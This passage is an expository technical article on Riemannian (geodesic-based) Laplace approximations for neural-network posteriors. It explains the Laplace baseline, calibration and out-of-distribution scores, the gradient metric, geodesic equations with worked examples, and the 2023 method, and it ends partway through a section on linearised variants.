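# Geodesic-based approximate posteriors for neural networks, and whether they improve uncertainty away from the training data

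## The Laplace approximation and how uncertainty away from the data is tested

A geodesic-based approximate posterior is used to estimate how uncertain a trained neural network's predictions should be. Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well, but they may give different outputs on an unfamiliar input. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over weights and use the spread of those outputs to measure uncertainty. Since 2023, several research groups have shaped that distribution by giving the space of weights a curved geometry, taken from the training loss, and moving away from the trained weights along geodesics, the locally shortest paths in such a space. They hope to get more accurate uncertainty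 estimates on inputs unlike the training data, where ordinary networks are often far too confident.

These methods grew out of a much older one, the Laplace approximation, and it is also the baseline they have to beat.

### From trained weights to a Gaussian

Write $\theta$ for the weights. Before seeing any data the modeller states a prior $p(\theta)$, nearly always a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance for every weight. The reciprocal of that variance is the prior precision, $\tau$. The data enter through the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the observed labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

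$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$, called the marginal likelihood or evidence, is an integral over all possible weights, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size.

A prediction for a new input $x$ averages over the posterior. In practice one draws $S$ sets of weights and takes the mean of their predictions,

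$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s),$$

which is the predictive distribution. If one sampled network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, the average is 0.5, although neither network was unsure.

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021), a survey and benchmark of the Laplace approximation, interprets the usual training loss as the negative log of the likelihood and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) as the negative log of a Gaussian prior. Ordinary training, which minimises the regularised loss $L(\theta) = -\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta) - \log p(\theta)$, therefore already finds the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, $\theta_*$.

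The Laplace approximation expands the same loss to second order around the peak:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta_*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_*)^{\top} H\, (\theta-\theta_*).$$

The first-order term vanishes because the gradient is zero at a minimum. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Since the posterior is proportional to $\exp(-L)$, replacing $L$ with this quadratic gives a Gaussian with mean $\theta_*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. It is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide in directions where the loss is flat. The method requires no retraining, so anyone can apply it to a network they have downloaded. But the Gaussian describes the posterior only near one minimum, and it is accurate only where the quadratic approximates the loss well.

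### Curvature and the prior precision

For a network with a million weights the Hessian has a trillion entries. It can also have negative eigenvalues, since training rarely stops at an exact minimum, and a negative eigenvalue would mean a negative variance. The standard remedy for the sign problem comes out of the chain rule, which splits the Hessian of the data part of the loss into two sums:

$$\sum_n J_n^{\top} \Lambda_n J_n \;+\; \sum_n \sum_c r_{n,c}\, \nabla^2_\theta f_c(x_n).$$

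$J_n$ is the Jacobian, the derivatives of the network's outputs $f$ with respect to its weights at training input $x_n$. $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_{n,c}$ is the residual, the gap between prediction and label for output $c$. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), $G$, keeps only the left-hand sum. It never has negative eigenvalues, and computing it requires only first derivatives of the network.

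One justification for discarding the second sum is that residuals are small after training, but residuals of exactly zero would be a sign of overfitting. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, preferred to justify it on the grounds that the sum is zero for any model that is linear in its weights. Using the GGN therefore amounts to replacing the network with its first-order expansion around $\theta_*$. This replacement matters a good deal for prediction.

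With the GGN, the covariance becomes $(G + \tau I)^{-1}$, which is still too large to store, so practitioners approximate it. A diagonal version ignores all correlations between weights, and Daxberger and colleagues found that it did significantly worse than the Kronecker-factored version (KFAC). KFAC treats layers as independent. It writes each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients passed back to it. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs then needs two matrices of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. Another approximation treats only the last layer as uncertain.

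Low-rank versions keep the few largest eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of $G$ and their eigenvectors. The Lanczos algorithm finds these from products of $G$ with a vector, so nobody ever has to write $G$ down. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, derive the variance along each eigenvector, which in the standard Bayesian case is

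$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda_j + \tau}.$$

In directions where the data constrain the weights, $\lambda_j$ is large and the variance is small. Where $\lambda_j$ is zero, the variance is $1/\tau$, the same as under the prior. Large networks have very many of these flat directions, so $\tau$ controls much of the spread of the whole distribution. Edeling and Coveney leave the flat directions out, while the low-rank option in the software library described in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) keeps them at the prior variance.

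How, then, to choose $\tau$? One can try several values on held-out data. The alternative is to pick the value that maximises the evidence, which the Gaussian makes computable:

$$\log Z \approx -L(\theta_*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2\pi}H\right).$$

The first term is higher for models that fit the data better. The second penalizes curvature, and so penalizes models that fit the data only with a very exact choice of weights. Together they act as an Occam's razor. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, showed that the estimate still selects sensible models when computed with the GGN and KFAC approximations, and that one can adjust $\tau$ by gradient steps during training, without a validation set.

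It can go wrong, though. Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero gives

$$\|\theta_*\|^2 = \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - \frac{1}{\lambda_j+\tau}\right).$$

The left side includes every weight in the network, while each flat direction contributes nothing to the right. In a heavily overparameterised network, the two sides can be equal only if $\tau$ is very small, which makes the prior variance very large. Edeling and Coveney encountered this problem and solved the equation inside the low-rank subspace instead. Many researchers also tune $\tau$ after training, so the covariance may use a different value from the one that produced $\theta_*$. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), who introduced the first of the geodesic methods in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, concede that this tuning has no theoretical justification and that the ordinary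 Laplace approximation depends on it heavily.

### Why samples from the Gaussian predict badly

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates the problem. Its output is the product $ab$, and the single training target is 1. Every point on the curve $ab = 1$ fits perfectly, and with a weak prior the MAP estimate is very close to $(1, 1)$. The Jacobian there is $(1, 1)$, so the GGN has no curvature along the direction $(1, -1)$, and with prior precision $\tau = 0.01$ the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 10 in that direction. A sample one standard deviation out has weights of roughly 8.1 and −6.1, which give an output of −49. The weights that fit well lie along a curve, but the Gaussian extends in a straight line, so most of its mass lies where the loss is high.

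Immer and colleagues illustrated the same problem with a real but tiny classifier with output $5\tanh(wx+b)$, trained on points labelled 0 to the left of the origin and 1 to the right. They compared the Laplace approximation with the true posterior, which they obtained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but far more exact sampling method. The true posterior is lopsided, with no mass on negative slopes $w$. The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian and so has to be symmetric, which puts some of its mass on negative slopes. Samples with negative slopes swap the two classes.

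Averaging such samples gives a model that fits even its training data poorly, which the literature calls underfitting. The effect is not subtle. On the banana dataset, a standard two-class problem in the plane, Bergamin and colleagues measured 86.7% test accuracy for the MAP network and 59.5% for the average of 100 Laplace samples, after tuning the prior. Without tuning it fell to 48.9%, no better than a coin. (Later work gives a geometric account of this failure, in terms of directions that leave the training predictions unchanged.)

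Linearised Laplace keeps the Gaussian and changes the network. When it makes predictions it replaces $f$ by

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta_*) + J(x)(\theta-\theta_*),$$

so that the output at $x$ is itself Gaussian, with mean $f(x,\theta_*)$ and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. In the toy model a step along $(1,-1)$ now changes the output by $(1,1)\cdot(1,-1) = 0$, and the prediction stays at 1 however far the sample goes. Immer and colleagues argue that this is the consistent choice and no mere patch: the GGN already assumed a linear model, so the predictions should come from that model too. On the banana data the linearised version recovers 87.0%. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, describe the result as the neural network's own prediction with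 error bars from a linear model, whose features are the network's Jacobian.

Those error bars can still be wrong. On a one-dimensional regression problem, Edeling and Coveney built linearised intervals that should have contained 95% of held-out points. The intervals contained about 75% with 100 training points and about 40% with 1,000. Part of the shortfall came from their low-rank restriction, which allowed at most 50 directions out of 2,701. Still, replacing the network with an approximation that is linear in its weights corrects the bad mean but doesn't guarantee intervals of the right width. Geodesic methods try to keep the original network and instead move the samples along curved paths through weight space.

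### Scores for uncertainty

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), one of four scores that recur in the experiments, is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the correct answer. A probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Regression uses a probability density instead. Weber and colleagues fitted a noisy sine curve, using the full GGN and choosing the prior precision by its evidence. Linearised Laplace had an NLL of 0.85, and sampled Laplace had 4.30.

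The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. A prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the first class is correct scores $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.14$. Some papers divide by the number of classes, so scores from different papers may be on different scales.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.06. An inaccurate model can still have a low ECE if its confidence is as low as its accuracy. In Immer and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, sampled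 Laplace had an accuracy of 21.7% and an ECE of 0.095, while linearised Laplace had an accuracy of 81.4% and an ECE of 0.084.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed from an uncertainty score for each input, such as the entropy of the predicted probabilities. It is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the training data, scores higher than a random familiar input. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.3 and two OOD inputs score 0.2 and 0.6, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all four scores by ten, for example, would leave it at 0.75.

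### Three meanings of good uncertainty away from the data

Papers in this area use "good OOD uncertainty" to mean at least three different things, and a method can achieve one without the others.

The most visible test is a plot in one or two dimensions that shows whether the predictive variance grows away from the training points. Linearised Laplace passes this test on the banana data, but the single MAP network does not. A harder version leaves a gap between two clusters of data. Foong, Li and colleagues (*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2019) showed that some approximations must fail it. If the posterior treats the output weights of a shallow network as independent, and the earlier weights are fixed, the network cannot be less certain in the gap than at both of its edges. A full covariance over the same output weights removes this restriction. Such plots are good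 at exposing this kind of failure, but they are poor evidence that a method works on images, where the variance can't be plotted across the whole input space and "away from the data" has no obvious meaning.

Ranking is the usual test on images. For example, a network trained on photographs of clothing is also given handwritten digits, and the AUROC measures how well its uncertainty separates the two. Digits have no correct label among the clothing classes, so the calibration of the predicted probabilities can't be measured on them. A method can also improve the AUROC while worsening calibration on the classes it was trained on. On this pair of datasets, Immer and colleagues found that sampled Laplace raised the AUROC from the MAP network's 0.864 to 0.945 but was badly miscalibrated on ordinary clothing images, where the ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.411. Linearised Laplace improved both figures,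 to 0.955 and 0.012. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set, it raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.843 but made the ECE slightly worse.

A method can also lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs without getting better at telling them apart from familiar ones. Daxberger and colleagues report that their most shift-robust Laplace variant cut a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on OOD images from 76.1% to 55.7%, but AUROC only rose from 92.1% to 92.4%, which is within the error bars. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, were more confident on the same images (65.4%) but had a higher AUROC (94.0%).

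Users most often need calibrated probabilities on data that have shifted but still have correct labels, such as rotated digits, blurred photographs, or tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training images. NLL and ECE apply directly to such data. In the same benchmark, all the Bayesian methods beat the MAP network on corrupted images. The shift-robust variant did best, with somewhat worse calibration on ordinary test images, but the researchers had picked it for its robustness to shift in their own earlier comparison, which makes it look slightly better than it is. They also tested a last-layer Laplace approximation on five datasets with realistic shifts, including the hospital slides, and found it much better calibrated than the MAP network. But it was only about as good as temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a single tuned number and uses no distribution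 over weights. Better calibration than the MAP network is therefore weak evidence that a posterior has the right shape.

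## How the loss surface defines a metric, geodesics and an exponential map

Moving samples along curved paths requires a rule for measuring the length of a path through weight space. The geodesic methods take this rule from the graph of the training loss, a surface whose height above each setting of the weights is the loss at that setting. With two weights this is a hilly surface in ordinary three-dimensional space, and with $K$ weights it is a $K$-dimensional surface in a space of $K+1$ dimensions. The methods measure each step through weight space by the distance it covers on the surface above. This distance equals the step's ordinary length where the loss is flat and is much greater where the loss changes steeply along the step.

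### The gradient metric

Let $h(\theta) = (\theta, L(\theta))$ be the point on the surface above the weights $\theta$, where $L$ is the regularised loss. A small step $v$ in the weights moves that point horizontally by $v$ and vertically by $\nabla L^{\top} v$. By Pythagoras the squared length of the step on the surface is

$$\|v\|^2 + (\nabla L^{\top} v)^2 = v^{\top}\left(I + \nabla L\, \nabla L^{\top}\right) v.$$

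The matrix in the middle, $G(\theta) = I + \nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$, is the gradient metric. It is a Riemannian metric, which means it gives each point a positive definite matrix that defines lengths and angles there and varies smoothly between points. Geometers call this construction a pullback because it carries Euclidean length from the surface back to the weights. Once $G$ is known, every later calculation takes place in the space of the $K$ weights, without the extra dimension.

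$G$ stretches length by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\|\nabla L\|^2}$ along the gradient and leaves it unchanged in every perpendicular direction. If the gradient has length 3, a step of 0.1 straight uphill measures about 0.32, while a step of 0.1 along a contour line still measures 0.1. At any single point, the metric therefore singles out only one direction in $K$, even for a network with a million weights. It can still shape a path, because the gradient changes along the path in a way that depends on the Hessian.

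At the MAP estimate the gradient is zero, so $G$ is the identity. The metric there is the same whether the estimate lies at the bottom of a ravine or in the middle of a plain. (In practice the gradient is only close to zero, so this holds approximately.)

The scale of the loss axis relative to the weight axes is also arbitrary, and changing it changes lengths on the surface. *Lagrangian Manifold Monte Carlo on Monge Patches* (Hartmann, Girolami and Klami, 2022) introduced the metric as the Monge metric, after the geometer Gaspard Monge, and made this scale an explicit parameter $\alpha$. The surface has height $\alpha L$, up to a sign that does not affect the metric, so the metric is $I + \alpha^2 \nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives flat space. Bergamin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ when they applied the metric to neural networks.

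### Geodesics and the exponential map

A curve $c(t)$ that runs from time 0 to time 1 has length

$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot c(t)^{\top} G(c(t))\, \dot c(t)}\; dt,$$

where $\dot c$ is its velocity. A geodesic is a curve that no small detour can shorten, at least between nearby points on it. The qualification matters. A great circle on the globe remains a geodesic after it passes the point opposite its start, although by then the other way round is shorter.

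Walking a curve faster or slower doesn't change its length, so length alone cannot determine $c(t)$. The usual remedy is to minimise the integral of $\dot c^{\top} G\, \dot c$ instead, which yields the same routes traversed at constant speed. The calculus of variations then gives one equation for each weight $k$:

$$\ddot c^{\,k} = -\sum_{i,j} \Gamma^k_{ij}\, \dot c^{\,i} \dot c^{\,j}, \qquad \Gamma^k_{ij} = \sum_l \frac{(G^{-1})_{kl}}{2}\left(\frac{\partial G_{il}}{\partial\theta_j} - \frac{\partial G_{ij}}{\partial\theta_l} + \frac{\partial G_{jl}}{\partial\theta_i}\right).$$

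The Christoffel symbols $\Gamma^k_{ij}$ are computed from the metric $G$ and its derivatives. If $G$ is the same everywhere, they all vanish, so the acceleration is zero and geodesics are straight lines.

One can fix both ends of the curve and solve for the route between them, or fix the start and the initial velocity and see where the curve goes. Sampling mostly needs the latter. The exponential map is the function that returns the endpoint:

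$$\text{Exp}_{\theta}(v) = c(1), \quad \text{where } c(0) = \theta \text{ and } \dot c(0) = v.$$

Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* that when the metric is the identity everywhere, the exponential map reduces to $\text{Exp}_\theta(v) = \theta + v$. Drawing $v$ from a Gaussian then gives a sample from the ordinary Laplace approximation. A geodesic method can use the same draw as an initial velocity and apply the exponential map instead of adding $v$ to $\theta$. The map is one-to-one near the starting point, but farther out two different velocities can lead to the same weights.

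Mechanics offers a useful way to think about these paths. A geodesic is the track of a particle that slides over the surface with no friction and no gravity, only the constraint of staying on it. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, build their sampler from this analogy. Such a particle keeps its kinetic energy, so

$$\dot c^{\top} G\, \dot c = \|\dot c\|^2 + (\nabla L^{\top}\dot c)^2$$

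never changes along the path. On a slope, part of a fixed speed goes into climbing, and less is left for moving through the weights.

A guarantee about the loss follows from this. Start at the MAP estimate, where $G$ is the identity, with velocity $v$. The surface speed is $\|v\|$ throughout, and the particle travels for one unit of time, so its track on the surface has length exactly $\|v\|$. A straight line between the two ends of the track can't be longer than the track. If the endpoint lies a distance $d$ from the MAP estimate in weight space and a height $r$ above it in loss, then

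$$d^2 + r^2 \le \|v\|^2.$$

In the toy network with output $ab$ and target 1, a straight step of length 10 along the flat direction gave an output of −49. With unit noise variance the loss is half the squared error, so the loss there is about 1,250. A geodesic with the same initial velocity, whatever its path, ends at a loss of no more than about 10. This bound excludes outputs as far off as −49, but still allows errors of more than four units.

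### Reducing the equation to a Hessian-vector product

The general form of the geodesic equation is impractical for neural networks because even a network with only a thousand weights has about half a billion distinct Christoffel symbols at every point of every path. The gradient metric avoids this problem because its derivatives cancel almost completely.

Write $L_i$ for the first derivatives of the loss and $L_{ij}$ for the second derivatives, which are the entries of the Hessian $H$. Away from the diagonal $G_{jl}$ is just $L_j L_l$, and the diagonal adds only a constant, so $\partial G_{jl}/\partial\theta_i = L_{ij}L_l + L_j L_{il}$. The bracket in the Christoffel symbol therefore contains six products. Four of them cancel in pairs, and the other two are both $L_{ij}L_l$. This leaves

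$$\Gamma^k_{ij} = L_{ij}\,\left(G^{-1}\nabla L\right)_k.$$

The inverse comes from the Sherman-Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of an outer product. Applied to the identity plus $\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$ it yields

$$G^{-1} = I - \frac{\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}}{1 + \|\nabla L\|^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G^{-1}\nabla L = \frac{\nabla L}{1+\|\nabla L\|^2}.$$

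Substituting this into the geodesic equation, with $v = \dot c$ for the current velocity, gives the short form that Bergamin and colleagues solve:

$$\ddot c = -\,\nabla L\;\frac{v^{\top} H v}{1 + \|\nabla L\|^2}.$$

The metric contains only first derivatives of the loss. Differentiating it to obtain the geodesic equation introduces second derivatives, but only through the number $v^{\top}Hv$, the curvature of the loss in the direction of travel. An automatic differentiation library can compute the product $Hv$ without storing the Hessian, by differentiating the scalar $\nabla L^{\top}v$ with $v$ held fixed. Hartmann and colleagues did form the Hessian, for problems with a few dozen dimensions at most. Their computation per step grew with the square of the dimension, rather than the cube that a general metric requires. Networks still require a lot of computation because a numerical solver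 has to evaluate the right-hand side of the geodesic equation at many points along each path, and each evaluation takes a pass through the training data.

The acceleration in this equation always lies along the gradient, but its sign depends on how the loss curves along the path. The acceleration points downhill where the loss bends upward, and uphill where the loss bends downward, as on the crest of a ridge. On an evenly tilted plane it is zero, however steep the tilt. A geodesic is a straight-ahead path on a curved surface, and any tendency towards low loss comes from the surface curving upward around a minimum.

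For short velocities one can see the by-product explicitly. Close to the MAP estimate the gradient after time $t$ is roughly $t\,Hv$, and integrating the acceleration twice gives

$$\text{Exp}_{\theta_*}(v) \approx \theta_* + v - \tfrac16\,(v^{\top}Hv)\,Hv.$$

The geodesic starts out as the straight step does, and the first correction is of third order in the velocity $v$. This correction is large where the Hessian $H$ is large and vanishes when $v$ lies in a flat direction, since then $Hv = 0$.

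These definitions assume a smooth loss, so Bergamin and colleagues use only smooth activation functions such as tanh. Squared error and the softmax loss are already smooth. ReLU, the most common activation, returns zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, and the kink at zero creates creases in the loss surface.

Suppose the loss is zero for $x < 0$ and $3x$ for $x > 0$, and a particle reaches the crease at $x = 0$ from the left with speed 1. Its horizontal speed has to drop at once to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, to keep its speed along the surface constant. But the second derivative is zero on both sides of the crease, so a solver that relies on automatic differentiation will compute zero acceleration everywhere, and the particle will continue up the slope at horizontal speed 1, as if the metric had not changed. Real ReLU losses also curve between their creases,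 so the error would be less extreme, but the solver would still integrate an equation that doesn't hold where the path crosses a crease.

### A valley worked exactly

One loss is simple enough to solve with pen and paper. Let there be two weights, $x$ and $y$, and let $L = ax^2/2$. The graph is a straight valley with a parabolic cross-section. The loss constrains $x$ and is indifferent to $y$, a crude version of a network with one direction that the data determine and one that they don't. The gradient is $(ax, 0)$, the Hessian has the single non-zero entry $a$, and the short form becomes

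$$\ddot x = -\frac{a^2 x\,\dot x^2}{1 + a^2x^2}, \qquad \ddot y = 0.$$

The valley is a bent sheet of paper, and it unrolls flat without stretching. One can confirm this from the formula for the Gauss curvature of a graph in *A Simple Method for Computing Singular or Nearly Singular Integrals on Closed Surfaces* (2015), a numerical analysis paper. The numerator is $L_{xx}L_{yy} - L_{xy}^2$, and here that is $a \cdot 0 - 0 = 0$. On the unrolled sheet geodesics are ordinary straight lines. So $y$ advances by its full velocity $v_y$, and $x$ advances until the arc length along the parabola equals $v_x$:

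$$v_x = \int_0^x \sqrt{1 + a^2s^2}\;ds = \tfrac12\left[x\sqrt{1+a^2x^2} + \tfrac1a \sinh^{-1}(ax)\right].$$

For $a = 1$ and a geodesic that starts at the origin with velocity $(3, 3)$, the equation for $x$ is $x\sqrt{1+x^2} + \sinh^{-1}x = 6$. At $x = 2.019$ the left side is 4.549 + 1.452 = 6.001, so the geodesic ends near $(2.02, 3)$, where the loss is about 2.04. The straight step would end at $(3, 3)$, where the loss is 4.5. Other velocities across the valley give the following results.

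| Velocity $v_x$ | Loss after straight step | Endpoint $x$ of geodesic | Loss after geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 4.17 | 8.69 |

The exponential map leaves movement in the flat direction unchanged and shortens movement in the steep direction, long steps much more than short ones. The loss grows with the square of the velocity after a straight step, but at most linearly after a geodesic, by the bound above.

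In this example, the shortening makes the approximate posterior too narrow in $x$. The loss is exactly quadratic across the valley, so the Gaussian from the Laplace approximation already had the right width in that direction. More data would increase $a$ and make the narrowing worse. Later work used the Fisher metric to address this problem.

The example also shows that a geodesic does not return to the minimum. The particle's velocity across the valley falls as it climbs, but never reaches zero or changes sign. If the particle with initial velocity $(3, 3)$ travelled for two units of time instead of one, it would end at $x \approx 3.11$ with a loss of 4.83. When weights are sampled this way, every particle stops at time 1, wherever it is on the slope.

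In a straight valley, a particle can avoid the slope by starting exactly along the floor. The well-fitting weights of a neural network usually lie along curves, where a particle that starts this way still drifts onto the slope. Suppose the loss is $5(\rho-1)^2$, where $\rho = \sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ is the distance from the origin, so that the perfect solutions form a circle of radius 1. A particle starts on the circle with speed 3, moving along the tangent. The gradient is zero at the starting point, so nothing turns the particle to follow the bend. The curvature of the loss begins to steer it around the circle only after it has drifted onto the outer wall.

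Because the surface is symmetric about its centre, the particle keeps its angular momentum as well as its energy, and together these give

$$\left(1 + L'(\rho)^2\right)\dot\rho^{\,2} = 9\left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho^2}\right).$$

Integrated numerically to time 1, the geodesic takes the particle 106 degrees round the circle, to a radius of about 1.57, where the loss is about 1.6. The straight step would have taken it only 72 degrees round, to a radius of 3.16, where the loss is 23.4. The geodesic therefore covers more of the valley and ends at a much lower loss. But the particle's outward velocity stays positive, so it never returns to the circle of perfect solutions.

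Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a sphere of minima, where a geodesic that starts at a minimum never settles at another. Adding a force that pulls the particle downhill does not fix this. The particle then oscillates about the valley floor forever, so their method adds friction.

### The metric's origin in Monte Carlo sampling

Statisticians had already used this geometry. Girolami and Calderhead (2011), in *Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods*, based a family of sampling algorithms on it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current parameters as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random momentum, simulates its motion over a surface whose height is the negative log of the target density, and proposes its final position as the next sample. The standard version uses a fixed "mass matrix", which the user has to tune and which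 amounts to a metric that is the same everywhere. Girolami and Calderhead replaced it with a matrix $G(\theta)$ that changes with position. They noted that if the surface is removed and only the kinetic energy remains, the particle follows geodesics. They credited Zlochin and Baram with trying to use the same structure in 2001, but the numerical integrator in that earlier work did not preserve the properties that a valid sampler needs.

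Girolami and Calderhead stressed that any positive definite matrix would do for $G$. Their own choice, the Fisher information plus a term for the prior, took a lot of computation because the equations of motion became implicit, and each step typically needed five or six rounds of iteration to solve. Bhadra (2011), in *Discussion of "Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods"*, observed that the full schemes also required matrix inversions and derivatives of the log-likelihood up to third order. Lan, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2012), in *Lagrangian Dynamical Monte Carlo*, tried to avoid the implicit equations, which they thought could cancel out the benefit of the geometry. Their version tracks velocity instead of momentum, which makes the steps explicit, but it still needs the Christoffel symbols and several determinants.

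Hartmann and colleagues proposed the gradient metric in this setting, largely for speed. Its inverse and determinant ($1 + \alpha^2\|\nabla L\|^2$) are quick to compute, and its Christoffel symbols have a closed form. They ran Lan and colleagues' sampler with it on three small logistic regression problems. On the German credit data, with 1,000 observations, drawing 20,000 samples took 71 seconds, against 202 with the Fisher metric. Because successive samples are correlated, a fairer measure is the number of effectively independent samples per second for the slowest-mixing parameter, which was 194 with the gradient metric and 68 with the Fisher metric.

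On the Australian credit data, however, the gradient metric did worse, 24 to 96. On two of the three problems, a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with no curved geometry was about twice as fast as the gradient metric and more than five times as fast as the Fisher metric. Hartmann and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the self-tuning sampler also adapts its path lengths. The gradient metric's clearest success was on a funnel-shaped distribution, very narrow at one end and wide at the other, where it recovered the correct spread and the self-tuning sampler did not.

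Samplers still use the metric. For example, *Geodesic Slice Sampler for Multimodal Distributions with Strong Curvature* (2025) includes it as one way to curve the space before searching along geodesics for new samples.

A badly chosen metric slows these Monte Carlo methods, but in the long run the samples still come from the right distribution, because an accept-or-reject test at the end of each proposed move corrects for the geometry. The moving particle is also affected by the height of the loss surface, not only its shape. The Laplace approximation, which took the metric from these methods, passes Gaussian velocities through the exponential map without the test or the pull of the loss surface. Every endpoint counts as a sample, so the metric directly determines the shape of the approximate posterior.

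The vertical scale $\alpha$ therefore matters more here than in a sampler, where it affects only efficiency. Hartmann and colleagues found that the most efficient value depended on the dataset and was often very small, and they used 0.01 in the comparisons above. They add that a small $\alpha$ need not make the metric nearly flat, since the gradients can be large. In the parabolic valley, the velocity $(3, 3)$ leads to $x = 2.02$ when $\alpha = 1$ and to $x = 2.96$ when $\alpha = 0.1$, so a user who drew many such samples would report a different uncertainty in each case.

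## The first Riemannian Laplace approximation (2023)

Passing Gaussian velocities through the exponential map gives an approximate posterior called the Riemannian Laplace approximation (RLA), which Bergamin and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Later versions use other metrics, but theirs uses the gradient metric. Sampling from it takes five steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way to get the MAP estimate $\theta_*$.
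2. Fit an ordinary Laplace approximation there, with covariance $\Sigma$.
3. Draw a velocity $v$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$.
4. Solve the geodesic equation from $\theta_*$ with initial velocity $v$ until time 1, and keep the endpoint as one sampled network.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough networks, and average their predictions.

Only step 4 differs from ordinary sampled Laplace, which would use $\theta_* + v$. For this step, Bergamin and colleagues used SciPy's Dormand-Prince Runge-Kutta solver with its default tolerances. The solver estimates its error at every integration step and takes shorter steps where the path bends sharply.

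They illustrate the effect with logistic regression on two linearly separable classes in the plane. They fix the intercept, so the posterior covers only two weights and can be plotted. The Gaussian puts a lot of mass where the true posterior is almost zero, and a sample from that region classifies badly. The geodesic with the same initial velocity ends in the tail of the true posterior, at weights that classify well.

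### Why the velocities have the ordinary Laplace covariance

RLA applies the Laplace approximation's second-order expansion to the loss as a function of the velocity, $\ell(v) = L(\text{Exp}_{\theta_*}(v))$. For short velocities the exponential map differs from the straight step $\theta_* + v$ only by a term of third order in $v$, which cannot affect a second-order expansion. So

$$\ell(v) \approx L(\theta_*) + \tfrac12\, v^{\top} H v,$$

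and the Gaussian over velocities has covariance $H^{-1}$, exactly as before.

Bergamin and colleagues give a more general derivation that does not assume the metric at the MAP estimate is the identity. They first rescale the velocities as $v = A\bar v$, with $A = G(\theta_*)^{-1/2}$, so that the ordinary length of $\bar v$ equals the length of $v$ under the metric. In the rescaled coordinates the Hessian is $AHA$, so the covariance is $A^{-1}H^{-1}A^{-1}$. Converting back to $v$ multiplies this by $A$ on both sides, which leaves $H^{-1}$. A general metric can also add second-order terms to the exponential map, but in the expansion of the loss these terms multiply the gradient, which is zero at the MAP estimate. The metric therefore affects where each velocity leads but not the distribution the velocities are sampled from.

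This agreement holds only near the MAP estimate. In the parabolic valley with $a = 1$, the map sends velocities near 3 across the valley to points that are closer together than the velocities were, which raises the density there by a factor of about 2.25. Even so, the ratio of this density to the density at the valley floor is only about a fifth of the same ratio under the true posterior. Yu and colleagues later addressed this bias with the Fisher metric.

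### Linearised and mini-batched versions

The linearised version of RLA replaces the network with $f_{\text{lin}}$, its first-order expansion in the weights. This changes the loss and therefore the surface. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ the new loss is

$$L_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_n \big(y_n - f_{\text{lin}}(x_n,\theta)\big)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

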